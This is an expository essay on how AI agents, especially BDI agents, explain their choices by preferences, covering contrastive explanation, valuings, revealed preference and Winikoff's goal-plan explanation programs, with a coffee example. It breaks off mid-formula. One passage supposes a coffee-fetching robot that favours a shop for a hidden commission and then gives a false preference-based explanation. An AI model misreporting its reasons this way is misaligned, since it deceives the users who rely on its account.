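# Explaining an agent's choice by its preferences: what it preferred and why the rejected option was worse

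## What it means to explain a choice by a preference

In a preference-based explanation, the chooser answers the question "why did you choose this?" by citing a preference for the chosen option over another. People often explain their choices this way, for example by saying they took the train because they dislike driving. Since the 1980s, AI researchers have also built programs that give such explanations, first systems that advise people on decisions and later software agents and robots that act on their own.

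*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, uses the example of Jo, an academic visiting another university who needs coffee. A machine in the kitchen makes poor coffee for free, but it requires a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee, also free but available only when Ann is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee at a high price. Jo cares most about quality, less about saving money, and least about the walk.

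Each of the three sources of coffee is an option, something the agent could have chosen. An option's outcome is what results if Jo takes it, which here includes the quality of the coffee, how much he spends and how far he travels. Quality, price and distance are attributes, the features Jo uses to compare his options. A preference ordering ranks options or outcomes from better to worse by the agent's own standard, which nobody else has to share.

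A list of priorities among attributes does not by itself determine how the options rank. Suppose Jo grades quality only as real coffee or imitation. Ann's pods and the shop then tie on quality, and Ann's office ranks first because it is cheaper. If he also ranks very good coffee above good coffee, and puts quality before everything else, the shop ranks first whatever it charges. Winikoff and colleagues put the kitchen last in their basic version and let the order of the other two depend on the situation, such as how much money Jo has and how far away each place is.

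### Fact and foil

When Jo brings a cup back from the shop and Ann asks him why, she probably has in mind something else he might have done. In the question "why X instead of F?", X is the fact (what the agent did) and F is the foil (what it did not do). The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses them in a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. A contrastive explanation covers only what made the difference between the fact and a foil.

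The right answer depends on the foil. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door, and someone explains that she was hot. This answers a listener who expected her to leave the door closed, but not one who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well. Similarly, if Ann asks why Jo went to the shop instead of her office, "I wanted coffee" doesn't answer her, because he would have wanted coffee in either case. It would answer someone who expected him to stay at his desk.

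People who ask why often leave the foil unsaid. Most authors Miller surveys hold that every why-question still has one, and that people are good at inferring it from wording and tone. He reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think some questions about a plain fact have no hidden foil, because the person asking is curious and wants the whole chain of causes.

Van Bouwel and Weber also sort contrasts by what varies in them, which helps show which contrasts a single preference ordering can explain. If Ann asks why Jo chose the shop rather than her office, his ordering of the two answers her question. If she asks why Jo went to the shop while another visitor used the kitchen, she needs to know how the two visitors' orderings differ, or whether they had the same options. If she asks why he is paying today when he drank from the kitchen machine yesterday, she needs to know whether his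 ordering or his options changed.

All of these questions are about something Jo did. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes them from hypothetical questions, which are about something the agent did not do. (A BDI agent, short for belief-desire-intention, is a program that selects plans for its goals based on its beliefs.) To answer "Why did you go to the shop instead of the kitchen?", Jo has to explain the choice he made. To answer "What would you have done if Ann had been in?", he has to suppose that a missing option was available and choose again. The two questions are easy to confuse because he can use the same preference ordering to answer both. But even if Jo correctly says that he would have drunk Ann's coffee, Ann still does not know why he went to the shop instead of the kitchen.

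### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people explain their own and others' behaviour. They mostly explain intentional behaviour by citing reasons, which Knobe and Malle define as the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which the agent formed an intention to act. Winikoff and colleagues take this division from Malle's 2004 book. Malle's *F.EX* (2000), a manual for classifying people's explanations, gives a simple test for telling the three apart. A desire can be fulfilled, and a belief can be true or false. A valuing expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking or enjoying it, and can't be fulfilled, true or false.

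Jo could offer one of each:

- Desire: "I wanted coffee."
- Belief: "Ann was not in her office."
- Valuing: "I like the shop's coffee better than what the kitchen machine makes."

*Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) describes desires as representing the end an agent strives toward, and beliefs as representing the path to it. In Jo's case, three paths lead to coffee. Neither his desire for coffee nor his beliefs about which paths are open determine which one he takes. He also needs an attitude that favours one open path over another. Valuings, which Winikoff and colleagues add to the beliefs and desires of a BDI agent, provide this attitude.

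Valuings have a modest place in Malle's own work. Malle, Knobe and Nelson describe reasons as primarily beliefs and desires in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*. The valuings in the manual are attitudes to a single thing, such as enjoying skiing, but Winikoff and colleagues turn a valuing into a comparison of the form "I preferred this to those". This changes the concept, because someone can like a thing without preferring it to the alternatives. Jo, for example, may like the shop's coffee very much but like Ann's more.

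People also explain choices by stating a belief and leaving the preference unstated. Malle and colleagues give the example of a woman who goes to an Italian café "because they have the best cappuccino". They class this as a belief, since it could be false, but it explains her choice only to a listener who assumes that she cares about good cappuccino. Similarly, when Jo says "the coffee is better at the shop", he states a belief about the coffee and leaves Ann to infer his attitude to it. Anyone who looked only for words like "prefer" and "enjoy" would therefore miss many explanations that rest on a preference.

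### Why an option was closed, and why an open one lost

A preference can explain why someone rejected one option, while his circumstances explain why he rejected another. Suppose that Ann is in, and that Jo has a staff card but no money. He drinks Ann's coffee. He can say that he did not go to the shop because he had no money, and that he did not use the kitchen because he prefers good coffee. These reasons cannot be swapped, because having no money would not stop him from drinking the free kitchen coffee, and his preference for good coffee alone would have sent him to the shop.

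Malle's manual classifies "I don't have any money" as a belief. Here, having no money rules out the shop before Jo compares it with anything, so Ann doesn't learn from this explanation how he ranks it. He may long for its coffee or think it overpriced. If she lends him some money, she removes the obstacle without changing his ranking. With "I prefer good coffee", by contrast, Jo compares two options that were both open to him.

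Winikoff makes a slightly different distinction, between why the agent was able to do what it did and why it chose to. Jo's money explains why he was able to buy coffee at the shop. Winikoff counts Ann's absence as part of why Jo chose the shop, because her office was then unavailable. However, Winikoff uses valuings only for options whose conditions held. The earlier program by Winikoff and colleagues, which works from a tree of the agent's goals and plans, follows the same rule. If Ann is out and Jo has both a staff card and money, the program's explanation is that he went to the shop because he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he prefers the shop to the kitchen. Ann's office is left out of the preference because it was not available.

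### A preference with and without its ground

If Jo says "I prefer the shop to the kitchen", Ann learns which option he ranks higher but not why. If he says "The kitchen was worse because its coffee is bad", she also learns how the rejected option fell short. She can then guess that Jo may change his habits if the university buys a better coffee machine for the kitchen, which she couldn't guess from the bare preference. One could also object that a bare preference only restates the choice.

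The coffee program can produce both sorts of explanation. The simplest is that the agent prefers one option to another in this situation. With more information about the attributes, the program can explain that the shop has the best-quality coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. Winikoff and colleagues also consider an agent for which other attributes can outweigh quality. That agent chooses the kitchen over the shop and explains that the kitchen's coffee is worse, but cheaper and a shorter walk away.

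People eventually run out of reasons for their preferences. If Ann goes on to ask why quality matters more to Jo than money, he may have no further reason to give. Someone else might still explain his preference by saying that he grew up in a family of coffee drinkers. Malle and colleagues call this a causal history of reasons, meaning background that led to the agent's reasons but that the agent did not weigh. In one of their examples, Kim does not vote because she is lazy. Nobody supposes that Kim thought "I am lazy; therefore I shouldn't vote". Likewise, Jo's upbringing may explain his preference even if he did not consider it when he chose the shop.

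### Explanation and justification

To explain a choice, an agent states what produced it, while to justify the choice, it states why the choice was good. Miller takes this distinction from Biran and Cotton. It matters a great deal for preferences because the same sentence can be used to explain or to justify. Suppose Jo walks to the shop every morning out of habit, without comparing any options. "It has the best coffee" is then a fair justification but a false explanation. If he went along because a colleague was in the middle of a story, that explains his choice but does little to justify the price.

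Two rules in Malle's manual show why people confuse explaining a choice with justifying it. A consideration counts as a reason only if the agent was at least dimly aware of it when acting, which ties reasons to what happened. The agent must also have regarded it as suitable grounds for the act, so giving a reason makes the act look sensible from the agent's point of view. An honest reason therefore explains the act and, in the agent's view, also justifies it, while a reason thought up afterwards may only justify it.

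Researchers disagree about how much this should worry the builders of artificial agents. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that plausible rationalisations after the fact are not acceptable when an agent's decision procedure is hard to interpret. He holds that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets do not meet this standard. Miller is more permissive, allowing that a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a likelier one when the aim is to win trust. He notes that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. Langley's standard is appropriate for a listener who has asked why the agent chose as it did, since a persuasive story about some other process does not answer that question.

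Langley's term "justified agency" can mislead here. He uses it to mean that an agent follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. In his example, a man runs red lights while driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and says afterwards that the friend's life had priority over traffic law. If that priority did guide his choice, he has explained it in the ordinary sense, by a preference that happens to be moral.

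### Where the idea comes from

Programs that explain choices by preferences grew out of decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose among options. Klein's thesis proposal, *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (1987), opens with the choice of what to do on a Saturday night in New York. The films worth seeing have long lines, the new Italian restaurant would exceed the credit limit, and the Broadway show means riding the subway late. In his technical example, a computer operator's system will crash if the print queue fills up. The operator can delete a large waiting file and anger its owner, print it on expensive paper, or go to the trouble of copying it to tape.

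Klein distinguished implicit from explicit models of choice. A program that tries the shop, then Ann's office, then the kitchen, because a programmer listed them in that order, has an implicit model. It doesn't contain the programmer's reasons for the order. In an explicit model, the programmer represents the factors behind the choice and a rule for combining them. Klein proposed using additive value functions, which score an option by summing a separate contribution from each attribute. A program with such a function can cite these contributions when a user asks why it chose an option.

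Advice of this kind needs justification because it may go against the user's intuition. Klein expected people to believe a recommendation only if the system could justify it convincingly, and he wanted them to be able to correct the value function when it could not. He used "explanation" and "justification" almost interchangeably, which did little harm in his setting because the argument for a recommendation came from the same function that produced it. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, addressed a related problem in medicine, where programs could hardly explain such advice to physicians without mathematics, although human analysts could do so intuitively. Klein and Shortliffe (1995) later published work on explaining such advice in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, under the title *A framework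 for explaining decision-theoretic advice*.

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller cites the experiment to argue that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the terms people use for one another. He criticizes most researchers on explainable AI for relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, rather than on research into how people explain themselves.

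In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) specify what an agent should be able to explain about its choices. They imagine a robot that plans and carries out a military mission and then answers a supervisor's questions. It should be able to state which alternatives it considered, why it selected one over the others, and what it expected of each, in terms of beliefs and goals that people find familiar. To do this, it needs to keep a record while deciding, including the options it rejects. Earlier agents for simulated military missions had kept records and given reasons on request, but Langley later pointed out that these agents linked actions to objectives without stating why some activities were preferable to others.

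## When citing a preference tells the listener something

Jo comes back from the shop with a cup of coffee, and Ann asks why he didn't use the kitchen machine. "I preferred the shop to the kitchen," he says. Someone could object that he has told her nothing, and argue like this:

1. Ann saw Jo go to the shop when he could have used the kitchen.
2. An agent chooses the option it prefers among those open to it.
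3. So Ann could already work out that Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen.
4. Jo's answer therefore adds nothing to what she saw.

The argument is sound if Ann knows that both premises are true. Dietrich and List (2016) make a similar complaint in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, using the example of someone who chose teaching over banking. They think the answer "because I preferred one to the other" is not very illuminating, and that we expect reasons instead.

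### Where the objection comes from

Economists have long argued about this sort of circularity. Irving Fisher held that "each man acts as he desires", and Sweezy replied that we discover people's desires only through the actions that the desires are supposed to explain. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* defends Fisher by arguing that all human action is by definition motivated, so an economist may assume that a desire lies behind an action and infer from the action which desire it was. This may answer Sweezy's objection, but if Ann inferred Jo's desire from his walk to the shop, she learns nothing more about the walk when he tells her the desire.

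In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson made a related complaint about the theory of consumer demand. Economists explained what people buy with indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally well. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe that the curves had the shape economists gave them, other than that the shape led to plausible demand. He proposed starting from choices instead, an approach that became revealed preference theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its simplest form: X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent chose X from some set that also contained Y. This makes the objector's second premise true by definition, because when Jo says that he preferred the shop, he is only saying that he chose it.

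Samuelson was less hostile to the older theory than this suggests. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured an approach based on ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another.

Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) criticized the idea that choices are our only evidence of preference. Martins describes Sen's later account of revealed preference, in which economists look for regularities in behaviour and judge its consistency without referring to anything else. On that approach, Jo's answer could only count as more behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that we can treat people's answers as behaviour, which helps explain why some are untrue, since a wish for privacy, for example, may influence what people say. We can also treat an answer as a report on the speaker's own mind, and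 only then could Ann learn from Jo something she could not have observed.

The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that collects fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random. For each direction, the agent estimates how much reward it will collect if it moves that way and then carries on as usual. It takes the direction with the highest estimate. If it moves right and someone asks why it didn't move up, one answer is that moving right has the higher expected reward. Erwig and colleagues call this a "trivial explanation". The listener still doesn't know which fruit the agent was after or whether it was avoiding lightning, so the researchers divide the reward into types.

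A listener can learn a little even from the trivial explanation that the agent chose the move with the highest estimate. During training, the agent sometimes moves at random in order to explore. Suppose it does so one time in ten, choosing among four directions. A listener who sees it move can be 92.5% sure that the move had the highest estimate, and the explanation removes the remaining doubt.

### What a preference adds to a choice

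In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) rejects defining preference in terms of choice. He argues that economists treat preferences as subjective states, which determine choices only together with beliefs. A choice is therefore only fallible evidence of a preference. Suppose Jo would rather have Ann's coffee than the shop's, but goes to the shop because he wrongly believes that Ann is out. Anyone who infers his preference from his choice will wrongly conclude that he prefers the shop's coffee.

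If a preference is a state that can cause a choice, Jo tells Ann something about what caused his choice when he says "I went to the shop because I preferred it to your office". He rules out other explanations that might have seemed likely to her, such as that he went out of habit without comparing his options, thought her office was closed, or couldn't use it. The objector overlooks these explanations by assuming from the start that Jo compared the options open to him and took the best.

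How much Jo rules out by citing a preference depends on how broadly he uses the word. Hausman takes preferences in economics to be total evaluations, judgements that one thing is better than another all things considered. Suppose Jo likes Ann's coffee best but thinks a visitor shouldn't keep using up a colleague's pods, so all things considered he prefers the shop. If he tells Ann so, she will probably take it as a remark about her coffee. Erik Angner disputes Hausman's account in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) and denies that economists need such an explicit definition. Even if they don't, Ann needs to know which sense Jo has in mind.

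Citing a preference is also more informative when there are several choices to compare. In an example from Dietrich and List, a person offered an apple, a banana and a coconut takes the apple, but takes the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No single ranking of the fruits fits both choices, so the hypothesis that someone's choices follow a ranking can turn out to be false. Dietrich and List add that the set of options has to be fixed first. An economist who is free to redescribe the banana as "a banana when there is no coconut" can fit a ranking to any choices at all, so the objection applies again.

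Hausman's reply is harder to apply to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists machines among the agents that have no states of mind, whose preferences we can only reconstruct from their choices. But a program can contain a ranking that plays the same causal role as a state of mind. Klein's value functions are an example, and a person can inspect one before seeing what the program recommends. If a program contains nothing like this, an observer can only construct a preference from its behaviour, and citing that preference tells the listener nothing beyond the behaviour itself.

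### What preferences rest on

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, explain preferences by the properties of options that move the agent. At any time, the agent has a set M of motivating reasons, such as "the coffee is good" or "it is free". It also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of reasons. The agent weakly prefers x to y (that is, ranks x at least as high as y) exactly when

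{R in M : R is true of x} ≥ {R in M : R is true of y},

where ≥ is the weighing relation. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences fit this pattern, across changes in what motivates it, if and only if they satisfy two axioms. One is that the agent is indifferent between options of which the same motivating reasons are true. The other is that when new reasons start to motivate the agent, its preference between two options stays the same if none of the new reasons is true of either.

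In their example, a woman compares health care that is cheap for her but not available to everyone with care that is available to everyone but not cheap for her. Her weighing relation ranks availability to everyone above cheapness, but if only cost motivates her, she prefers the cheap care. If she also comes to care whether everyone has access, her preference reverses, although her weighing relation stays the same. A listener could foresee this reversal if told that she was thinking only of cost, but not if told only that she preferred the cheap care.

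The account has the same weakness as the ranking of fruits. Dietrich and List imagine a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant until he starts to care whether Bordeaux is served at dinner. He then prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine, which seems to break the second axiom. They answer that he must also have started to care about how sophisticated the food is. That is plausible in this case, but a theorist who adds an unnoticed reason whenever a choice doesn't fit the account could make it fit any choice.

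### Measuring what Ann learns

We can make the objection more precise by measuring information in bits. A listener who gives a statement probability p and then learns that it is true gains −log₂ p bits. That is zero bits if she was already sure of it, and one bit if she gave it a probability of one half.

Suppose Ann knows that the shop, the kitchen and her office were all open to Jo. He ranks them without ties, and she considers the six possible rankings equally likely. When she sees him choose the shop, only the two rankings with the shop first remain, so she gains log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. If Jo then says that he prefers the shop to the kitchen, she gains 0 bits, because both remaining rankings already imply it. If he says instead that he prefers the kitchen to her office, she gains 1 bit and knows his whole ranking. So under these assumptions, the objector is right about Jo's actual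 answer, but not about everything Jo could tell Ann about his preferences.

Suppose a new café opens, and Ann wonders whether Jo will switch to it. If the café is equally likely to fall anywhere in his ranking, she gives him a one-in-four chance of switching, since there is one place for it above the shop and three below. Knowing how he ranks the kitchen and her office doesn't change that chance. But if he has told her that quality comes first, and she knows that the café's coffee is better than the shop's, she can predict that he will switch. Dietrich and List count this as an advantage of explaining choices by properties. New options often combine familiar properties, but a ranking inferred from past choices covers only the options in those choices.

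Jo's original answer also becomes informative if Ann isn't sure that he could have used the kitchen. Suppose she knows that her office was open and thinks Jo is equally likely to have a staff card or not. Each of the six rankings can occur with or without a card, which gives twelve equally likely cases. With a card, Jo goes to the shop in the two cases where he ranks it first. Without one, he goes there in the three cases where he ranks it above her office. He prefers the shop to the kitchen in four of these five cases, so Ann gains −log₂(4/5), or about 0.32 bits, when he tells her this. If he gives this preference as his reason for not using the kitchen, he also implies that he had a card. Only two of the five cases fit that, so she gains about 1.32 bits.

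Ann may also doubt that Jo chose by preference. Suppose all three places were open, but she thinks there is an even chance that he followed a habit unrelated to his ranking, with each place equally likely to be his habit. Seeing him go to the shop leaves that chance at one half. If he then tells her that he chose by preference, she gains 1 bit. If he says only that he prefers the shop to the kitchen, without claiming that this is why he went, she gains about 0.42 bits.

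Real listeners seldom start from even odds. Ann has probably tasted the kitchen coffee and expects most people to avoid it. If so, she learns less from hearing that Jo avoids it too.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for a useful answer. Jo can tell Ann something new without explaining his choice, so the conditions do not all serve the same purpose.

**The foil was available.** Suppose Jo has no staff card and Ann knows it. When she sees him pass her office and go to the shop, three preference rankings remain possible, and he prefers the shop to the kitchen in two of them. If he tells her he has that preference, she gains about 0.58 bits. But the preference doesn't explain why he went to the shop, since he couldn't get into the kitchen anyway. The foil therefore has to be available for the preference to explain his choice, but not for it to give Ann information.

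**The listener could not already infer the ordering.** The objector's case fails this condition. A listener can sometimes infer an agent's reason as well as his ranking. Suppose Ann knows that Jo cares about quality, price and distance, and always decides by whichever he puts first. The kitchen and her office are both cheaper and nearer than the shop, so when he goes to the shop, she can already tell that he puts quality first. If he instead weighs the three against one another, she can't be sure, so it is worth his telling her.

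**The answer specifies how the rejected option was worse.** A preference alone can be informative, as when Jo tells Ann how he ranks the kitchen and her office. But Ann needs to know how her office was worse to predict what Jo will do about the new café, and to learn that he avoided her office out of politeness rather than because of her coffee. The difference cited must also be one that influenced the agent's choice. Dietrich and List point out that many people who buy yoghurt ignore whether it was sustainably produced. Such a buyer's yoghurt may have been the more sustainable one, but telling a listener so does not explain why he bought it.

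**Citing a preference is informative when the preference also holds in other cases.** In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last piece of fruit in the basket, which is an apple, or take nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. "I preferred nothing to an apple" is true of her choice but would mislead a host who was deciding whether to buy apples. "I didn't want to take the last piece of fruit" accounts for her choice in both situations.

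Describing the options in more detail can make a preference more stable. As *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out, someone may have no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" because the choice depends on the circumstances. But too much detail makes the preference useless. If Jo says he prefers the shop to the kitchen on a wet Tuesday with twenty minutes before a seminar, Ann may never see the same situation again. He needs to mention only the circumstances that would change his choice.

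Some researchers doubt that people have stable preferences to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which people construct an overall preference when asked for it, and the framing of the question influences the result. On this view, people often cite the particular respects in which they prefer an option only afterwards, to rationalize their preference. If so, Jo may sincerely say that quality comes first and then choose the cheapest coffee tomorrow.

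**The foil is the alternative the listener had in mind.** When all three places were open, Ann gained one bit by hearing that Jo prefers the kitchen to her office. But he chose neither, so this doesn't tell her why he went to the shop. The number of bits measures how much is new to her, whether or not she asked about it. Miller describes explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer relies on what he believes the listener believes. If Ann wants to know why Jo didn't come to her office, he doesn't answer her by criticizing the kitchen. Researchers have tested how such mismatches affect users.

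Jo could meet all five conditions by saying, "I knew you were in, but the shop's coffee is better than yours, and I'll usually pay more for better coffee." This assumes that Ann was wondering about her own office and didn't already know what he would say.

### Whose preference the agent cites

Suppose that Jo, instead of choosing for himself, sends a robot to fetch coffee, and it returns with the explanation "You prefer good coffee to cheap coffee". The robot has justified its choice by Jo's preferences rather than its own. Jo already knows what he likes, but he learns what the robot took his tastes to be. If he is trying to save money this month, he can correct the robot, much as Klein wanted users to be able to correct a value function. Ann, who overhears, may also learn something about Jo.

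Jo's preferences explain the robot's choice only if the robot represented them correctly and chose by them. The robot may have last month's information about him, or its maker may have programmed it to favour the shop in return for a commission. In the second case, "You prefer good coffee" could be true of Jo, but as an explanation of the choice it would be false rather than trivial. The robot would give Jo more to check if it said "I took you to care most about quality, and I chose on that basis". Jo can judge whether the robot is right about him, and he or someone else can test whether it chose on that basis by changing the settings and seeing whether it chooses differently.

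When such a robot says "I preferred the shop", it could be referring to Jo's preferences or to an objective of its own, such as saving its battery. If the robot used the kitchen because its battery was low, it should cite the battery. "You prefer a shorter walk" would be the wrong explanation even if Jo dislikes walking.

What Jo prefers is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Sen, notes that people choose partly from commitments such as traditions and moral maxims, and concludes that we can't treat preferences both as judgements of welfare and as the basis of choice. Suppose Jo buys from the shop out of loyalty to its owner, although he enjoys Ann's coffee more. If a robot goes to the shop and explains that "you prefer it", it is right about what Jo would have chosen but wrong about which coffee he would enjoy more. Jo can only tell whether the robot served him well if it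 also says whether it was trying to match his choice or his enjoyment.

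## Finding the preference in an agent's goals and plans

A robot that fetches coffee can report a preference only if its program contains one or someone can infer one from what it did. In a BDI agent, the natural place to look for a preference is the goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's goals and the ways it can achieve them. Winikoff and colleagues based their explanation program on such a tree, which fits many platforms for building BDI agents.

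### The coffee tree

The leaves of the tree, its lowest nodes, are actions, such as paying at the shop. An action can have a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. For example, going to the shop has the postcondition that the agent is at the shop, which is a precondition of getting coffee there.

Every node above the leaves is a goal. Some goals require the agent to complete all the branches below them, sometimes in a set order. Others require it to complete only one branch, so the branches are its options. An option can have a condition, and the agent can take the option only if it believes the condition holds.

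For Jo's coffee, the tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (one of three options)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (all steps, in order)
    - Get a staff card (one of two options)
      - Fetch own card, if the agent has one
      - Borrow a card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (all steps, in order)
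    - Go to the office
    - Get a pod
    - Get coffee from Ann's machine
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (all steps, in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee at the counter

The agent starts at the top of the tree, picks a source of coffee whose condition holds, and works through the steps below it. If a step fails, it goes back up to the nearest choice and tries another option. The tree contains two choices, one between sources of coffee and one between staff cards. A preference could affect what the agent does only at these points.

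### Collecting the reasons

The program that Winikoff and colleagues published in 2021 takes three inputs: a tree, a record of the agent's actions, and a question of the form "why did you do A?" If A isn't in the record, the program returns a special value meaning that the question makes no sense. Otherwise it collects reasons of four main kinds:

1. Desires. These are the goals above the action. The program skips any goal that needs only one of its branches, because the branch is more informative. "I wanted shop coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".
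2. Conditions that held. These include the action's preconditions and the condition of each option the agent took on the way to it. Jo could pay at the shop because he had money.
3. Conditions that failed. If an option was closed, the reason is the condition that closed it, such as Ann's being in her office when she was out.
4. Valuings. If an option was open and the agent didn't take it, the reason is that the agent preferred the option it took.

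The program searches only those branches of the tree in which something happened before the action, since later events could not have influenced it.

Winikoff and colleagues then add two more kinds of reason. One is that an action was needed for a later one, as when the agent paid because it had to pay to get coffee. The program gives this reason when the earlier action brings about something that the later action requires.

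The other deals with failure. Suppose Jo goes to Ann's office first, finds that her machine is broken, then walks to the shop. Ann is still in, so the condition on her coffee still holds. The rule for valuings would then imply that Jo preferred the shop to Ann's office, although he tried her office first. The program avoids this mistake by treating failed options separately, and answers that Jo tried to get pod coffee and failed.

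### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff uses a simplified version of the function in his 2026 paper and works through a case in which the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Someone asks why it fetched its own card. The full answer has six factors:

1. Desire: it wanted kitchen coffee.
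2. Belief: it had its own card.
3. Belief: a staff card was available.
4. Belief: Ann was not in her office.
5. Valuing: it preferred fetching its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
6. Valuing: it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Three goals are above the action in the tree, but "get a staff card" and "get coffee" each need only one of their branches, so "get kitchen coffee" is the only desire in the answer. The second and third factors are the conditions of the two options the agent took. Ann's office was not an option because she was absent. The two valuings, one for each choice in the tree, cover the options that were available.

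This is a long explanation for fetching a card, and the 2026 version can also filter out factors unrelated to a particular foil.

The two versions differ in which earlier choices they include in an explanation. If someone asks instead why the agent got coffee from the kitchen machine, the 2021 rules include the choice between cards, because the agent made that choice on the way. The 2026 version collects valuings only from choices directly above the action in the tree, so its explanation would still mention that the agent had its own card, but not that the agent preferred using that card to borrowing one.

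A programmer can also fix the order in which the agent considers its options, for example by listing the kitchen first, then Ann's office, then the shop, and having the agent take the first one that is open. The 2026 function then generates no valuings for that choice and reports failed conditions only for options earlier in the list. In the staff-card case, the explanation loses Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee, which leaves four factors. The programmer may have had a good reason to put the kitchen first, but the program doesn't contain that reason, as with Klein's implicit models.

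### What a bare valuing rests on

The sixth factor is surprising because Jo cares most about quality, yet an agent fetching coffee with enough money for the shop reports that it preferred the kitchen's bad coffee. Winikoff's function generates this valuing whenever the agent took the kitchen option and the condition on the shop option held. It doesn't use a ranking. If the agent had gone to the shop in the same circumstances, the function would have generated the opposite preference, and it would generate a preference even for an agent that chose by tossing a coin.

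Winikoff's test of explanation length illustrates the problem. He generated 1,000 random trees and chose actions in them to explain. Where the agent could take its options in any order, he randomly marked the conditions on the rejected options true or false. The function generates a valuing for each rejected option whose condition was marked true, although no agent compared these options. This is harmless in a test of length, but it means a valuing from this function is no evidence that the agent had a preference beforehand.

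Citing the sixth factor therefore restates the choice, so the objection that such answers are trivial applies unless the listener didn't know the shop was open.

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) uses a stricter rule. It explains agents written in AgentSpeak, a language for programming BDI agents. It generates a valuing only if two plans for the same goal were both available and there is separate information that the agent preferred one of them. The paper does not specify where this information comes from. It could be an order among the plans, priorities that a designer set, or the agent's own evaluation of the plans. Each factor also has a time stamp, because an agent may perform the same action many times for different reasons.

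AgentSpeaX also adapts the rule to Jason, a version of AgentSpeak in which the agent takes the first plan in its program whose condition holds. For a Jason agent, it generates valuings only if the program has preference information beyond this order. Suppose the agent uses the kitchen because the kitchen plan comes first. If someone asks why it didn't go to the shop, AgentSpeaX generates no valuing. This is better than inventing one, since the accurate answer is "the kitchen plan came first".

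### Adding the ground

To explain a preference, the program needs information about how the options differ. In the 2021 version, designers label each source of coffee with its quality, cost and distance. The program works out the distance from the agent's starting point.

Labels alone don't determine a preference, because no option is best on every attribute. The shop has the best coffee, but the other two options are free. The designers therefore specify the agent's ranking separately. To explain the choice in English, the program compares the labels and takes into account how important each attribute is.

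Suppose the agent starts near the shop, buys coffee there, and someone asks why it paid. If quality matters most, the program outputs four reasons: (1) the agent had money, (2) the shop has the best coffee and quality is the most important attribute, (3) the agent had to pay to get the coffee, and (4) it wanted shop coffee. The second reason replaces the bare valuing.

If quality and price matter equally to the agent and distance matters less, the program's explanation is instead that the shop is better than the other two places on quality and distance. This is true but leaves out that the shop is the most expensive of the three, so a listener might wrongly conclude that the agent gave up nothing that mattered to it.

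When the agent takes kitchen coffee over shop coffee because it is cheaper and closer, the program adds that the agent did so even though quality is the attribute that matters most to it. This tells the listener what the agent gave up as well as what it gained.

If this sentence replaced the sixth factor, Ann would know that the agent hadn't mistaken the kitchen's coffee for good coffee. Winikoff says designers can easily add such annotations to the 2026 version to get more precise reasons.

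### Where the annotations come from

The annotations began as a way for agents to choose plans. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, describe a robot that arranges meals for an elderly person. It takes four of the person's values into account: desire (getting the meal they want), health, wealth and sustainability. Designers mark the plans with numbers that show how much each one raises or lowers these values. Across a whole meal, the changes add up as follows:

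| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local company | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a cheaper multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

Two of the figures for local pizza are averages because good and bad weather are equally likely, and the robot plans to walk there in good weather and drive in bad.

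Every value v has a target, T(v), and a current level of satisfaction, S(v), which falls over time if nothing is done to promote it. The designers also specify how much the value matters for the goal in question, which Cranefield and colleagues call its salience. A program called a constraint solver then finds the course of action that minimizes

Σ salience(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²,

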